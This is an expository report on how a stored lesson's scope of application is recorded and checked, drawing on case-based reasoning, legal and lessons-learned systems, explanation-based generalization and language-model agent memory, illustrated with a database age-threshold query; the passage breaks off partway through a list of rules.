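# Recording when a learned lesson applies: case-based reasoning, legal precedent, clinical guidelines and agent memory

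## What a lesson's scope is

The scope of a lesson is the range of situations in which following it helps. Advice drawn from one case can do harm in another that looks the same, so anyone who stores advice for later use needs to record when it applies. Several fields worked on this problem long before language models existed. Case-based reasoning, a branch of artificial intelligence, solves new problems by adapting the stored solutions of old ones. Common-law courts decide whether an earlier ruling governs the dispute before them, and medical bodies write guidelines that specify which patients they cover. More recently, researchers have built AI agents that write down lessons from finished tasks and read them before later ones, and these agents have the same problem.

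*COUNTERMEM* (Pu, Tang and Zhang, 2026) gives a small example. An agent has to query a database for people aged "at least 18". It writes the condition `age > 18`, which leaves out everyone who is exactly 18. A check of the result exposes the mistake, the system tries `age >= 18` on the same database, and the new query passes. The system stores a correction that says to include the boundary value. A later request asks for people "strictly above 18". The column and the number are the same, but applying the stored correction would wrongly include people who are exactly 18.

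In this report, a *lesson* is a stored piece of advice drawn from past experience and meant to guide later tasks. Its *source episode* is the task or event it came from, here the request for people aged at least 18.

### How an agent's memory works

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, a large set of numbers fixed by training. A language-model agent runs such a model in a loop. The model reads the task and the record of what has happened so far, then writes an action, such as a database query or an edit to a file. Other software executes the action and returns the result to the model as text. This loop doesn't change the weights, so an agent that makes the boundary mistake on Monday is likely to make it again on Tuesday unless something outside the model carries the correction over.

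*From Storage to Experience*, a survey of the field by Luo, Tian and colleagues (2026), defines an agent's memory as an external store that sits beside the frozen weights. At each step the agent acts on its standing instructions, its latest observation and any items it has retrieved from the store. *Retrieval* means selecting stored items for a new task, usually by how similar they are to it. A common method uses a second model to turn every text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get nearby lists, and then picks the stored items whose lists are nearest to the new task's. These items enter the prompt, the text that the model reads before it acts.

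Anthropic's *Memory tool* documentation describes a simpler commercial version. Claude keeps text files in a directory, looks through the directory before starting a task and opens the files it needs. The documentation lists applying lessons from past interactions to new tasks as one use. In its example, a user wants help with a customer's ticket, and Claude opens a file of guidelines that contains the line "Always address customers by their first name". The line includes no conditions for when it applies, though it would not suit every customer.

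Some stored items are longer than one-line lessons. A *skill*, for example, is a document that contains a procedure for an agent and a short description of when to use it. The same questions of scope apply to both.

A lesson can influence an agent only as text in a prompt, and the agent may not follow a lesson that has been retrieved. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) points out that a record's presence in the context does not show that the agent used it. The agent may also *abstain*, acting without any stored lesson because it judges that none applies.

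### True scope and recorded scope

Whether a lesson helps is a question about results, and results need a score. A *verifier* is a program or test that scores the result of a task. For the age query it compares the rows that the query returns with the rows it should return; for a repair to a program it runs the program's tests. Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Agents Remember?*, let the score run from 0 to 1 and average it over an agent's possible runs, since the same agent can act differently on the same task. If $J$ stands for that average score, the effect of a lesson on a task $x$ is

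$$\Delta(x) = J(\text{agent with the lesson}, x) - J(\text{agent without it}, x).$$

The *true scope* of the lesson is the set of situations in which following it gives a better result than not following it ($\Delta > 0$).

This definition makes true scope depend on the agent as well as on the advice. If the agent's draft already contains `age >= 18`, the correction changes nothing and $\Delta$ is zero. For a model that never makes the boundary mistake, the lesson's true scope is empty, even though the advice is correct. Scope can also be narrower than a whole task. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* stresses that a memory may be relevant to a task but not help with a particular decision within it. For example, the boundary lesson doesn't help the agent decide which tables to join.

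A lesson's *recorded scope* is whatever the store contains about when the lesson applies. It may be wider or narrower than the true scope, since no agent has a list of all the situations in the true scope. A *use condition* is a recorded statement of what must hold for the lesson to be followed. For the age correction, Pu and colleagues record two conditions, that the question asks for "at least" the threshold and that the column and the number have compatible types. Their instructions to the model that writes the conditions include two useful requirements. An agent must be able to check the condition on a new task, and the condition must be one that could be false for a task that looks similar. "The user wants a correct answer" fails the second requirement. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, formalizes the same idea by defining a skill's applicability condition as a yes-or-no function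 of what the agent observes and its current goal, separate from the procedure itself.

An *exception* records when a lesson must not be followed even though its use conditions hold. Suppose a database stores the year of life a person is in, so a newborn has the value 1 and a seventeen-year-old has the value 18. A request for people aged at least 18 meets both use conditions, but the correct comparison is `> 18`, because `>= 18` would include seventeen-year-olds. The record would need the exception "not where the column counts years of life". In *Remembering Is Not Enough*, Hao, Cai and colleagues (2026) store both use conditions and exceptions for every lesson, and a matching exception overrides a matching use condition.

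The request for people strictly above 18 is a *look-alike*, a situation that resembles the source episode but in which the lesson is wrong. Following a lesson there, or anywhere else outside its true scope, is a *misapplication*. This includes cases where the draft was already right and the lesson leaves it unchanged, although the only harm then is some extra reading. A *missed application* occurs when the agent does not follow a lesson inside its true scope, for example by ignoring the correction when somebody asks for people "18 or older".

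How often each failure occurs depends on how widely the record is drawn. Here are three possible records for the age correction, from the narrowest to the widest, for an agent that follows the lesson exactly when the record tells it to:

| Recorded scope | "at least 18" | "18 or older" | "strictly above 18" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request contains the words "at least" | correct use | missed application | correctly ignored |
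| The request includes the threshold itself | correct use | correct use | correctly ignored |
| The query compares a column with a number | correct use | correct use | misapplication |

A lesson has a true scope $T$ and a recorded scope $R$. Misapplications are the situations in $R$ but not in $T$, and missed applications are those in $T$ but not in $R$. For any lesson, widening $R$ can remove missed applications and add misapplications, but it can't add missed applications or remove misapplications. The same kind of trade-off arises in retrieval systems, where a threshold sets how similar a memory must be to enter the prompt. *PersistBench* (2026), a benchmark of unwanted memory use, finds that a stricter threshold reduces such use but causes more failures on tasks where a memory would have helped.

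Whether a narrow or a wide record works better depends on the mix of tasks. Suppose an agent always writes the strict comparison when it has no lesson to apply, and that of 100 requests, 60 contain "at least", 25 use other inclusive wording and 15 are strict. The narrowest record yields 75 right answers and the widest 85. If the mix is 40, 20 and 40 instead, the narrowest yields 80 and the widest 60. The two kinds of error may also differ in how much harm they do. A missed application leaves the agent where it would have been with no memory, whereas a harmful misapplication spoils a task it would have got right.

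The middle row of the table avoids the trade-off because it states the feature that makes the correction right. But it is harder to check. A program can search a request for two words, but someone or something has to interpret the request to decide whether it includes the threshold. For example, many people who write "over-18s" mean to include eighteen-year-olds.

### Relevance, executability and correctness

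A lesson *applies* to a situation when the situation is within the lesson's true scope. Three other properties are easy to confuse with this one and easier to measure.

A lesson is relevant to a task if both are about the same subject. The boundary lesson is relevant to the request for people strictly above 18, but it does not apply. Older work on agents formally distinguished relevance from applicability. In AgentSpeak, a 1996 language for programming agents, a programmer gives each plan a triggering event and a context. *On the Formal Semantics of Speech-Act Based Communication* (Vieira, Moreira and colleagues, 2011) calls a plan relevant if its trigger matches the event that has occurred, and applicable if its context also follows from the agent's beliefs. One plan in the paper sets the goal of booking concert tickets. It is relevant whenever a concert is announced, but applicable only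 if the agent likes the artist. This test uses the scope as recorded, so a plan that AgentSpeak counts as applicable can still do harm if the programmer forgot a condition or one of the agent's beliefs is false.

In AgentSpeak, every applicable plan is also relevant. In retrieval by similarity, a memory can apply without resembling the query. In an example from *Jetriever* (2026), an agent recalls a user's nut allergy when the user asks about it, but does not use it when the user wants a recipe. The allergy is relevant to the recipe in the ordinary sense, but the two texts share no words or surface topic, and most retrieval measures resemblance between texts. Retrieval by similarity can therefore miss memories that apply, as well as return lessons that do not. Some systems add a second decision after retrieval to address this. In *Hippo* (2026), the agent itself picks the applicable experiences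 from those that a similarity search returns. *Towards Strategy-Level RSI for Skill-Augmented Agents* (2026) describes the second decision as a choice between loading a skill and abstaining, which depends on the consequences of using the skill.

Executability means that the agent can carry out the lesson's steps. *Don't Offer What Can't Be Done* (Ashkenazi, Kloz and Ulianchenko, 2026) describes the customer-care assistant of Wix, a website-hosting company. Three users send the message "I want to connect a domain", and the assistant has a skill for that. One user has already connected a domain, another is on a free plan that does not allow it, and the third does not own the site. The skill is relevant to all three requests but would stop before completing any of them. Wix puts such skills behind a *gate*, a check that a lesson must pass before a system stores it or lets it influence an action.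 This gate hides every skill whose stopping conditions hold for the user's account.

A skill that cannot run rarely helps anyone, so a skill must almost always be executable to be applicable, but being executable is far from enough. When the user asks for people strictly above 18, the query with `age >= 18` runs without an error but wrongly includes people who are exactly 18. Ashkenazi and colleagues likewise caution that a skill that passes their gate may still not be what the user wants.

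A lesson is correct, in the sense meant here, if it was right in its source episode. A verifier confirmed the age correction there, and that confirmation remains true even when the agent misapplies the correction elsewhere. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write in *When Successful Memories Mislead Embodied Agents* that "historical success does not imply current applicability". They study agents that act in simulated households and read records of earlier successful runs. Some records contain commands in an older format than the current simulation uses. These records are relevant and describe real successes, but an agent that copies the old commands can fail a task it would have completed without them. The remedy in this case is to translate the commands and leave the rest of the record unchanged. A lesson's scope can therefore depend on the form in which the agent stores it.

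A correct lesson can also stop applying as time passes. Luo and colleagues observe that knowledge about a changing environment is usually conditional, and that outdated knowledge often still looks relevant and fails without any visible sign. If a shop shortens its refund period from 30 days to 14, a stored lesson about the 30-day rule stops applying immediately, even though customers' requests read the same as before and nothing in the memory store has changed.

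### Defective lessons and misplaced ones

A lesson may do harm because it is defective or because an agent misapplies it. Hao and colleagues trace a case of each kind in teams of agents. In the first, an agent has to move balls to target locations in a planning puzzle. Its lesson permits dropping a ball only when the agent is carrying it and the target is "reachable and valid". The agent's observations never show whether a target is reachable and valid, so it can't tell when to let go, and it picks up and drops the same ball over and over. This lesson is defective because it fails in the situations it was written for. In the second case, a critic, which is an agent that reviews other agents' answers, has learned that when a source lists several directors, it should keep only the one directly credited for the film. The lesson had helped with questions about directors. But when the team has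 to name the composer of the film *Step Across the Border*, the critic misapplies this sound lesson by treating the question as one about directors, and rejects the right answer, Fred Frith.

The ball lesson needs new wording because it contains a clause that the agent cannot check. Hao and colleagues' system deletes that clause, whereas narrowing the lesson's scope would have left it in force wherever the lesson still applied. The director lesson should keep its wording, since a rewrite might make it worse on the questions where it works well, and only its recorded scope needs fixing. It is not always this clear which repair a lesson needs. "Replace `>` with `>=`", stored with no condition, is either a bad rule or a good rule with its scope missing, depending on what one takes the rule to be for.

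Choosing a repair requires knowing that the lesson caused the harm, and the outcome of a single run is not enough to establish that. *Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026) warns that runs can fail for reasons other than bad content in a skill, and succeed for reasons other than the skill. The usual solution is *paired replay*, which means running the same task with and without a lesson and comparing the scores. Hao and colleagues run the whole team twice with the same settings and random seed, once with a single lesson in the prompt of the agent that owns it and once with no lessons for any agent. On the composer question, the score is 1 without the director lesson and 0 with it. The ball lesson also lowers its task's score, so the comparison shows that a lesson did harm but not which kind of fault caused it.

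Paired replay measures $\Delta$ for one task and one lesson alone, so a lesson that works only in combination with others may look useless. It also cannot detect differences that the verifier misses. For example, if the database contains nobody aged exactly 18, the strict and inclusive queries return the same rows and the verifier gives them the same score. The replay then shows no effect, whichever query the user asked for.

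## How case-based reasoning uses similarity to decide what applies

In case-based reasoning, a *case* is a record of a problem and its solution, often with a note of how well the solution worked, so it contains both a lesson and the episode it came from. Many cases don't state when they apply. The system follows a case when the new problem is similar enough to the old one, so the similarity measure determines the case's scope.

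Aamodt and Plaza (1994), in *Case-Based Reasoning*, describe a doctor whose patient reminds him of someone he treated two weeks earlier, so he reuses that diagnosis and treatment. They add that this works if the two patients share important symptoms rather than, say, hair colour. The doctor knows which similarities matter, but a program needs a way to determine them.

### The four steps

Case-based reasoning goes back to Roger Schank, who argued in the early 1980s that people solve problems and learn largely by remembering earlier episodes. Janet Kolodner, a member of his group at Yale, built CYRUS, which Aamodt and Plaza regard as the first case-based reasoner. It answered questions about the travels and meetings of Cyrus Vance, a former US Secretary of State. CYRUS grouped similar episodes under a description of their shared features and indexed each episode by the features that distinguished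 it from the others in its group.

Aamodt and Plaza divide case-based reasoning into four steps: retrieve, reuse, revise and retain. Suppose a system has stored a request for people aged at least 18, together with the corrected condition `age >= 18`, and somebody now asks for orders worth at least 50. The system retrieves the age case because it is the most similar one stored. Orders have no age, so the system reuses the old solution by swapping in the new column and number, which gives `total >= 50`. It then revises the solution by testing the query and repairing it if the test fails. Finally, it retains whatever may be useful later, for example by storing the orders request as a new case.

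A request can resemble a stored case but need a different query. If the request is for people strictly above 18, the system retrieves the same case in the first step and swaps nothing, because the column and the number already match. Only the test in the third step can then stop the wrong query.

### Working out a similarity score

The simplest similarity measure compares the new problem $q$ with a stored problem $p$ one feature at a time and adds up the results. Hatalis, Christou and Kondapalli (2025), in *Review of Case-Based Reasoning for LLM Agents*, write it as

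$$\text{sim}(q, p) = \sum_{j=1}^{d} w_j \, \text{sim}_j(q_j, p_j),$$

where $d$ is the number of features, $\text{sim}_j$ measures how alike the two problems are in feature $j$, and the weight $w_j$ sets how much that feature counts. If each $\text{sim}_j$ lies between 0 and 1 and the weights add up to 1, the total also lies between 0 and 1. The system retrieves every case whose total reaches a cut-off $\tau$, or just the case with the highest total.

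Here is the calculation for the stored age case and two new requests, with five features of equal weight:

| Feature | Weight | "People strictly above 18" | "Orders worth at least 50" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of task (compare a column with a number) | 0.2 | 1 | 1 |
| Table | 0.2 | 1 | 0 |
| Column | 0.2 | 1 | 0 |
| Number | 0.2 | 1 | 0 |
| Whether the request includes the boundary value | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
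| Total | | 0.8 | 0.4 |

The look-alike scores twice as high as the orders request, on which the correction would help. A cut-off of 0.6 therefore produces a misapplication on the look-alike and a missed application on the orders request. Any cut-off low enough to include the orders request also includes the look-alike, so changing the cut-off doesn't solve the problem.

For the orders request to score higher than the look-alike, the boundary feature must weigh more than table, column and number together, since both requests match on the kind of task. With the current weights, the look-alike leads by 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. If the boundary feature gets 0.6 and every other feature gets 0.1, the look-alike scores 0.4 and the orders request scores 0.7. Every comparison that includes the boundary value then scores at least 0.7, and every strict comparison scores at most 0.4. A cut-off of 0.6 therefore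 has the same effect as the use condition "the request includes the boundary value", although nobody has written that condition down.

These weights suit only this case. Suppose the system also learned from the same request that queries on the people table should leave out closed accounts. That lesson holds for both strict and inclusive requests, but under the new weights a strict request on the same table scores 0.4, so the system fails to retrieve the lesson. Some systems avoid this by attaching weights to individual cases or solutions, which records numerically when each one applies. Aamodt and Plaza mention Protos, which stores how important each feature is to each case's solution, and PATDEX, a system for diagnosing technical faults, which keeps a table of weights linking each feature to the diagnoses for which it matters.

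Systems can also learn the weights from results, strengthening the features that led to the case after a success and weakening them after a failure. Suppose the system halves the weight of every matching feature after a misapplication, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. The equal weights in the table become 0.17 for each of the first four features and 0.33 for the boundary. The look-alike now scores 0.67, which still passes the cut-off of 0.6, so the system misapplies the case again. After this second failure, the weights become 0.125 and 0.5. The look-alike then scores 0.5 and the orders request 0.625, so the system treats both correctly.

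None of this works if the description has no boundary feature, because the strict request then matches the stored case on every feature and scores 1, whatever the weights. The system's designer doesn't have to foresee the condition under which a lesson holds, but does have to include the feature on which that condition depends. Even with the right features, the method is fragile. Rodriguez Martinez (1998), in *A Probabilistic Exemplar Based Model*, objects that a weighted sum can be sensitive to the chosen weights, can fit noise in the data and is hard to justify theoretically.

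### Recording failures and differences

Researchers knew that similarity could mislead, and they built several systems that record more about when a case applies. CHEF, which Kristian Hammond wrote in the 1980s, plans Szechwan recipes by altering old ones. It adapted a recipe for beef and green beans to make stir-fried beef and broccoli, and a simulation of the cooking predicted soggy broccoli. CHEF used its causal rules to trace the failure to the liquid that meat gives off when it fries, which makes a crisp vegetable soggy. It repaired the recipe by frying the two ingredients separately. It then indexed the failure by the features that predicted it, a stir-fry with meat and a crisp vegetable. When a later request for chicken and snow peas had those features, CHEF predicted the problem before it started planning.

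For the age query, this method would start from the wrong result for people strictly above 18 and explain that `>=` includes the boundary value, which the request excludes. This explanation doesn't depend on the table, the column or the number, so one failure on people also helps prevent the same error in a later request for orders strictly above 50. CHEF's record is similar to an exception but more general, because it is kept in a separate memory of failures that the planner checks whichever old recipe it uses. The method requires a causal model of the domain, and Aamodt and Plaza note that CHEF assumes its model is strong enough to give the feedback it needs for repairs. If the model identified the number 18 as the cause of the failure, the record would lead the system to avoid good cases and leave the fault in place.

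Many domains have no such model. Porter, Bareiss and Holte (1990), in *Concept Learning and Heuristic Classification in Weak-Theory Domains*, describe Protos, a program for such domains that learns to classify cases from an expert who explains its mistakes. Each feature has links, called remindings, to the categories or cases it suggests, and other links, called censors, to those it counts against. Protos combines the remindings from a new case's features to guess its category, then compares the case with that category's most typical examples. Where features don't match exactly, it looks for a connection between them in the expert's explanations. Rodriguez Martinez lists some of the strengths Protos assigns to these explanations: 1.0 for "is equivalent to", 0.9 for "enables", and a factor of 0.6 if the expert added "sometimes".

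Protos also stores difference links between neighbouring cases, which are cases that differ in only one or a few features. Each link names those features. If a match is weak, Protos follows the links to see whether a neighbour fits better. In the database example, the system would store "people strictly above 18" as a second case with the solution `age > 18`, and link it to the first case by the feature "includes the boundary value". If a strict request first matched the "at least" case, it would differ from that case in the feature the link names, and the system could follow the link to the right case. The link marks where one case stops applying and its neighbour starts to apply, but only for that pair. HYPO and CATO, programs for legal argument, make much more use of such differences, while ripple-down rules and lessons-learned systems write conditions or exceptions into the advice itself.

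The researchers tested Protos on the diagnosis of hearing disorders. Jergen's *Audiology Database* contains 200 training cases and 26 test cases. In *A Reply to Reich's Book Review of Exemplar-Based Knowledge Acquisition*, Bareiss (1991) explains that the expert took patients in the order they came to a large clinic, to make the test more realistic than if the order had been hand-picked. As a result, the most common category in training did not occur in the test. Bareiss also writes that the researchers chose the domain partly because it suited Protos and an interested expert was available, and he expects worse performance in domains without those advantages. The experiment can't establish how often difference links prevent a misapplication, because a look-alike may turn up only once in a hundred patients and there were only 26 test cases.

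### Ranking cases by how easily they adapt

In the 1990s, Barry Smyth and Mark Keane questioned the assumption that the most similar case is also the easiest to adapt. In their *adaptation-guided retrieval*, a system checks its adaptation rules while choosing a case. It rejects cases that its rules can't adapt to the new problem and ranks the others by how much work the changes would take. They developed the method in Déjà Vu, a program that designs control software for industrial plants.

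Suppose the database system has rules for swapping a column and for swapping a number, but none for changing a comparison sign. For the orders request, the age case needs two swaps, so the system accepts it despite its similarity of 0.4. The request for people strictly above 18 would need `>` in place of `>=`, and no rule makes that change, so the system rejects the case despite its similarity of 0.8. If a programmer later adds a rule that turns `>=` into `>` for strict requests, the system can safely use the case for that request too. The method stores nothing new in the case, because the case's scope depends on adaptation rules that all cases share. The system still has to detect that the request is strict.

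Smyth and Keane also gave the field a term for the reach of a case. The *coverage* of a case is the set of problems that it can solve, meaning that the system can retrieve it for the problem and adapt its solution successfully:

$$\text{Coverage}(c) = \{\, t : c \text{ solves } t \,\}.$$

For the age case and the two swapping rules, the coverage includes requests for orders worth at least 50 and for parcels weighing 20 kilograms or more, as long as retrieval finds the case for them. Since nobody can list all future problems, Smyth and Keane estimated coverage from the case base by treating each stored problem as new and checking which other cases could solve it. They used the estimate to decide which cases a system could delete and still solve the same problems.

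Coverage is close to true scope, but it doesn't account for how the agent would do without the case. The age case therefore covers just as many problems for an agent that never makes the boundary mistake. If answers are simply right or wrong, true scope is coverage minus the problems the agent would solve without the case.

### The argument for similarity, and the trouble with look-alikes

The best reason to rely on similarity is that people often can't state the conditions under which a lesson holds. Protos's designers had this problem in mind. Porter and colleagues report that programs built on explicit generalizations are largely ineffective in domains with weak theories, and Aamodt and Plaza connect the problem to Wittgenstein's observation that no list of necessary and sufficient features defines concepts such as "chair". Stored examples can still be useful in such domains.

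Two industrial systems that Aamodt and Plaza describe give this argument some practical support. At Lockheed, operators had to decide which aircraft parts to heat together in a large oven. The job had no theory behind it and only a few experienced people could do it well, but a system that recalled earlier loads went into regular use in 1990. At General Dynamics, engineers first wrote rules for choosing and fitting valves on ships. The rules worked well at first but proved brittle and hard to maintain, so the company switched to cases, which the developers organized using the old rules. In under a year the new system handled 20,000 problems that standard procedures didn't cover, and cut costs by about 10%, or $240,000. That saving is relative to manual work, so it doesn't measure the advantage of cases over rules.

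Its defenders can add that a poor match is not always a problem. Schank and Leake (1989) point out that an old episode that seems not to apply may still suggest a good explanation to someone who sees how to use it. The revision step can catch a bad solution, and the retention step stores the failure as a new case that can be retrieved instead of the old one. In the database example, the system now has two cases, "people aged at least 18" with `>=` and "people strictly above 18" with `>`. They have the same table, column and number, so only the boundary feature determines which is nearer to a new request. Even with equal weights, the request for orders worth at least 50 scores 0.4 against the first case and 0.2 against the second, so a system that takes the nearest case chooses correctly. Storing the second case has narrowed the scope of the first without the system having to write a condition.

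This fails when another case scores higher than the correct one. Suppose the store also contains "orders worth strictly more than 100", with the solution `total > 100`. The request for orders worth at least 50 matches this case on the kind of task, table and column, and scores 0.6. The correct case scores 0.4, so the system retrieves the wrong one and leaves out every order worth exactly 50. Adding a case about an inclusive request for orders would fix this, but the system would then need both a strict and an inclusive case for every table.

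Revision can also fail to catch a bad solution. Aamodt and Plaza observe that the outcome of a medical treatment may take months to appear, and they recommend marking the case as unevaluated in the meantime. A database query returns a result immediately, but a result with a few extra rows looks like a correct one. Unless a test checks for the correct rows, the system may retain the bad solution as a success and use it again.

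Experience with similarity matching led much of the field towards a second check. Aamodt and Plaza describe many systems as using a quick match to find plausible cases, then choosing among them by trying to explain the remaining differences. Similarity works well for the first step, where an irrelevant candidate does little harm. Cases that only look relevant cause problems mainly when the same similarity score is also used to make the final choice.

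### From chosen features to learned retrieval

Language-model agents usually replace hand-chosen features with embeddings, the lists of numbers that a model computes from a text. If $E(q)$ is the list for the new task and $E(p)$ the list for a stored one, the usual measure is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\text{sim}(q, p) = \frac{E(q) \cdot E(p)}{\lVert E(q)\rVert \, \lVert E(p)\rVert}.$$

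With an embedding, nobody has to choose features, and the word "strictly" has some influence on $E(q)$ even if no designer thought of it. But a designer can't look up how much the boundary counts or raise its weight for one lesson. The two requests for people share a subject, a column and a number, while the orders request shares little with them beyond the words "at least", so an embedding is likely to rank the look-alike first, as the equal weights did.

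In *Memento*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to learn from results which cases to retrieve. Their agent answers research questions using web search and other tools. One language model, GPT-4.1, plans the work, and another, usually o4-mini, carries it out. After each task, the system stores a case containing the task, the plan and whether the answer was right. For each new task, it puts $K$ old cases into the planner's prompt, including failures as well as successes.

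The researchers compared two ways of choosing those cases. One takes the $K$ stored tasks whose embeddings are most similar to the new task's. The other trains a small neural network to estimate $Q(s, c)$, the probability that the agent will succeed on task $s$ with case $c$ in its prompt, and takes the $K$ cases with the highest estimates. During training, the penalty is $-\ln Q$ if the task succeeds and $-\ln(1 - Q)$ if it fails, so an estimate of 0.9 gives a penalty of about 0.1 after a success and 2.3 after a failure. If the age case repeatedly led to failures on strict requests, the network's estimate for that case on such requests should fall, even though the texts look alike.

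They ran the agent for five rounds on questions from seven sets of general-knowledge questions, with these scores in per cent:

| Case memory | Round 1 | Round 3 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.65 | 82.62 | 84.47 |
| Chosen by similarity | 79.84 | 83.09 | 84.85 |
| Chosen by the learned estimate | 80.46 | 84.10 | 85.44 |

The learned choice beat similarity in every round, but never by much more than a point. The agent without cases improved by almost six points over the five rounds, so the cases can't account for most of the rise in the other two rows. The questions came from a pool of about 3,000, and Zhou and colleagues note that later rounds brought fewer and fewer unfamiliar ones.

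Cases made a larger difference in other experiments. The average share of answers that a model judged correct rose from 72.2% with no cases to 77.9% with one, and peaked at 78.5% with four. Adding more made it slightly worse, which the researchers attribute to noise from irrelevant examples. They also collected cases from four of the question sets and tested the agent on the other three, where the cases added between 4.7 and 9.6 points. Cases can evidently help with questions of an unfamiliar style. But these are averages, so they don't show how many questions the agent got wrong because it read a misleading case.

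The learned estimate is in one sense a recorded scope, since the system stores information about when each case is worth using, but it is not a use condition. A person can't read it or correct it for a single case, because one network serves all the cases. It also gives no case a fixed boundary, because the system always retrieves the top $K$ cases, even when none of them applies. Whether it retrieves a particular case therefore depends on which others it has stored.

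A cut-off on $Q$ would be the wrong way to decide when the agent should abstain, because $Q$ estimates how well the agent does with a case, whereas true scope depends on how much better it does with the case than without it. Suppose the agent solves an easy kind of task 90% of the time alone and 85% of the time with a certain case, and a hard kind 20% of the time alone and 35% with it. With a cut-off of 0.5, the agent would use the case on the easy tasks, where it does harm, but not on the hard ones, where it helps. To abstain at the right times, the system would also have to estimate how often the agent succeeds without a case, which it could learn only by running some tasks that way.

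## Conditions and exceptions written into a lesson

An older alternative to a learned estimate like Zhou and colleagues' is to write the conditions into the stored item, so that a person or a program can check them before following it. The conditions can come from the person who had the experience, from an explanation of why a solution worked, or from an expert who corrects a mistake.

### Lessons-learned systems

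Companies, government agencies and armed forces have kept databases of lessons since the late 1980s, according to *Intelligent lessons learned systems* (Weber, Aha and Becerra-Fernandez, 2001). Staff write a lesson after a project or operation, analysts edit it, and colleagues are supposed to search the database before making similar decisions. *Active Case-Based Reasoning for Lessons Delivery Systems* (Weber, Aha and colleagues, 2000) describes a database that belonged to the US military's Joint Center for Lessons Learned and contained 908 lessons. Each lesson had 43 fields, including keywords, the task, a discussion of the context and a recommended action. The most useful fields for finding a lesson held free text, so a program couldn't test whether a new plan met a lesson's conditions.

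The researchers therefore designed a format that a program can check. Aha, Weber and colleagues (2001), in *Bridging the Lesson Distribution Gap*, divide a lesson into four parts:

- the task that the lesson can change, such as preparing the standard medical inventory for an operation;
- the applicability conditions, which are questions paired with the answers that the lesson expects, such as "Is the climate tropical? Yes";
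- a suggestion, in this case to add a third to the medical inventory;
- an explanation, which records the event behind the lesson and can justify using it again.

The applicability conditions are use conditions as defined earlier. The format has no separate field for exceptions, but an author can often write an exception as another question. For the age correction, that question might be "Does the column count years of life?", with the answer "No".

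*An Intelligent Lessons Learned Process* (Weber, Aha and colleagues, 2000) makes scope part of the definition of a lesson, which should modify a process "under the conditions for which that lesson applies". Those conditions are usually based on one experience and the lesson writer's judgement of what mattered in it. Organizations check that a lesson is factually and technically correct before they store it, but this shows only that the lesson was right in the episode it came from.

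### Delivering a lesson inside the planning tool

A well-written condition has no effect if nobody reads it. Aha and colleagues talked to staff and intended users at the US Navy, NASA and other organizations, and found that people did not use the separate tools for searching lessons. To benefit from such a tool, a planner has to believe the database contains something useful, remember it at the right moment, have the time and skill to find the lesson, and interpret it correctly.

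They considered two other ways to get lessons to people. An organization can rewrite its standing procedures to include each lesson, as the US Army does, but some lessons are exceptions that don't fit into general rules. It can also email lessons to people, but recipients have to remember them when a suitable situation comes up, perhaps months later.

The researchers put the lessons inside the software that planners already use. HICAP is a planning tool that breaks a military operation into tasks and subtasks. The researchers added a module called ALDS, which monitors the plan as the user builds it. When the user reaches a task that a lesson can change, ALDS compares the lesson's conditions with the current state of the plan. If the match is good enough, ALDS displays the lesson, and the user can have the tool make the suggested change to the plan.

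ALDS scores how similar a lesson's conditions are to the plan's state and shows the lesson if the score passes a threshold, even if some conditions do not hold. This makes the module useful when some answers are missing, but it can also show a lesson that does not apply, as other similarity matching can. The medical lesson, which is meant for the tropics, has one condition about the inventory's size and one about the climate. If the inventory has the standard size but the climate is cold, half of the conditions hold. Whether the planner sees the lesson then depends on the threshold and on how much a contradicted answer lowers the score.

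To test the module, Aha and colleagues simulated evacuations of civilians from dangerous countries. They took 11 lessons from a Navy database of 5,120, choosing ones that were clear and relevant to evacuations, and rewrote them in the new format. They then generated 100 random starting situations. For each one, a simulated user made a plan with the lessons and another without them, and a program that included chance events evaluated each plan ten times. The plans used about three lessons each, with these average results:

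| Measure | Without lessons | With lessons | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the operation | 39 h 50 min | 32 h 48 min | −18% |
| Time until evacuees get medical help | 29 h 37 min | 24 h 13 min | −18% |
| Casualties among evacuees | 11.48% | 8.69% | −24% |
| Casualties among friendly forces | 9.41% | 6.57% | −30% |
| Casualties among enemies | 3.08% | 3.14% | +2% |

The differences are large, but they are weak evidence. The researchers built the evaluation program themselves and based it on the available lessons, so following a lesson was likely to raise the score. They also arranged the situations so that lessons would often apply, so the experiment can't show how well the conditions stop a lesson from being applied to a situation that only looks similar. The two time savings have t-values of 1.60 and 1.39, which are significant at the lenient 10% level only in a one-sided test.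 The researchers also compared using lessons with having none, because simulating a person who searches a database was too difficult. Weber, Aha and colleagues had already applied the same approach to planning trips in *Active Delivery for Lessons Learned Systems* (2000).

The work also includes a military lesson whose condition lost a detail when people converted it from text. The lesson recommends bringing military air traffic controllers to a civilian airport during an evacuation, because military flights overload the civilian controllers. Its text lists a rapid build-up of military flights as part of the context. In the version for HICAP, the only condition is that the base is a commercial airfield. An airport that receives two military flights a day would meet that condition, although two flights are unlikely to overload the controllers. The text gave the reason for the lesson, and someone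 who derived the condition from that reason would have kept the build-up of flights.

### Deriving the condition from an explanation

*Explanation-Based Generalization* (Mitchell, Keller and Kedar-Cabelli, 1986) describes how a program can learn a general condition from a single example if it can prove why the example worked. The program includes in the condition only the facts that the proof uses.

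The program needs four inputs: a goal concept, which defines what the program has to recognize; one example of that concept; a domain theory, a set of rules and facts about the subject; and an operationality criterion, which limits the learned condition to terms that are easy to check. Pu and colleagues' requirement that an agent be able to check a condition on a new task serves the same purpose as the operationality criterion.

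In the paper's main example, a program learns when it is safe to stack one object on another. By definition, stacking is safe if the lower object is not fragile or the upper one is lighter. The program sees a red box on a blue end table. The box has a volume of 1 and a density of 0.1, so the theory gives it a weight of 0.1. The theory assigns every end table a default weight of 5, so the box is lighter and the stack is safe.

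The program then goes backwards through the proof and replaces the particular objects and numbers with variables wherever the rules allow it. The result is

$$\text{Volume}(x, v) \land \text{Density}(x, d) \land (v \cdot d < 5) \land \text{EndTable}(y) \rightarrow \text{SafeToStack}(x, y).$$

The colours are left out because no step of the proof used them. The box's volume and density remain as variables, because any object that weighs less than 5 would work.

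The same procedure works on the age query. Suppose the system has stored the request for people aged at least 18 with the corrected condition `age >= 18`, and its domain theory contains three rules:

1. A request for a quantity of "at least *n*" covers everything for which the quantity is *n* or more.
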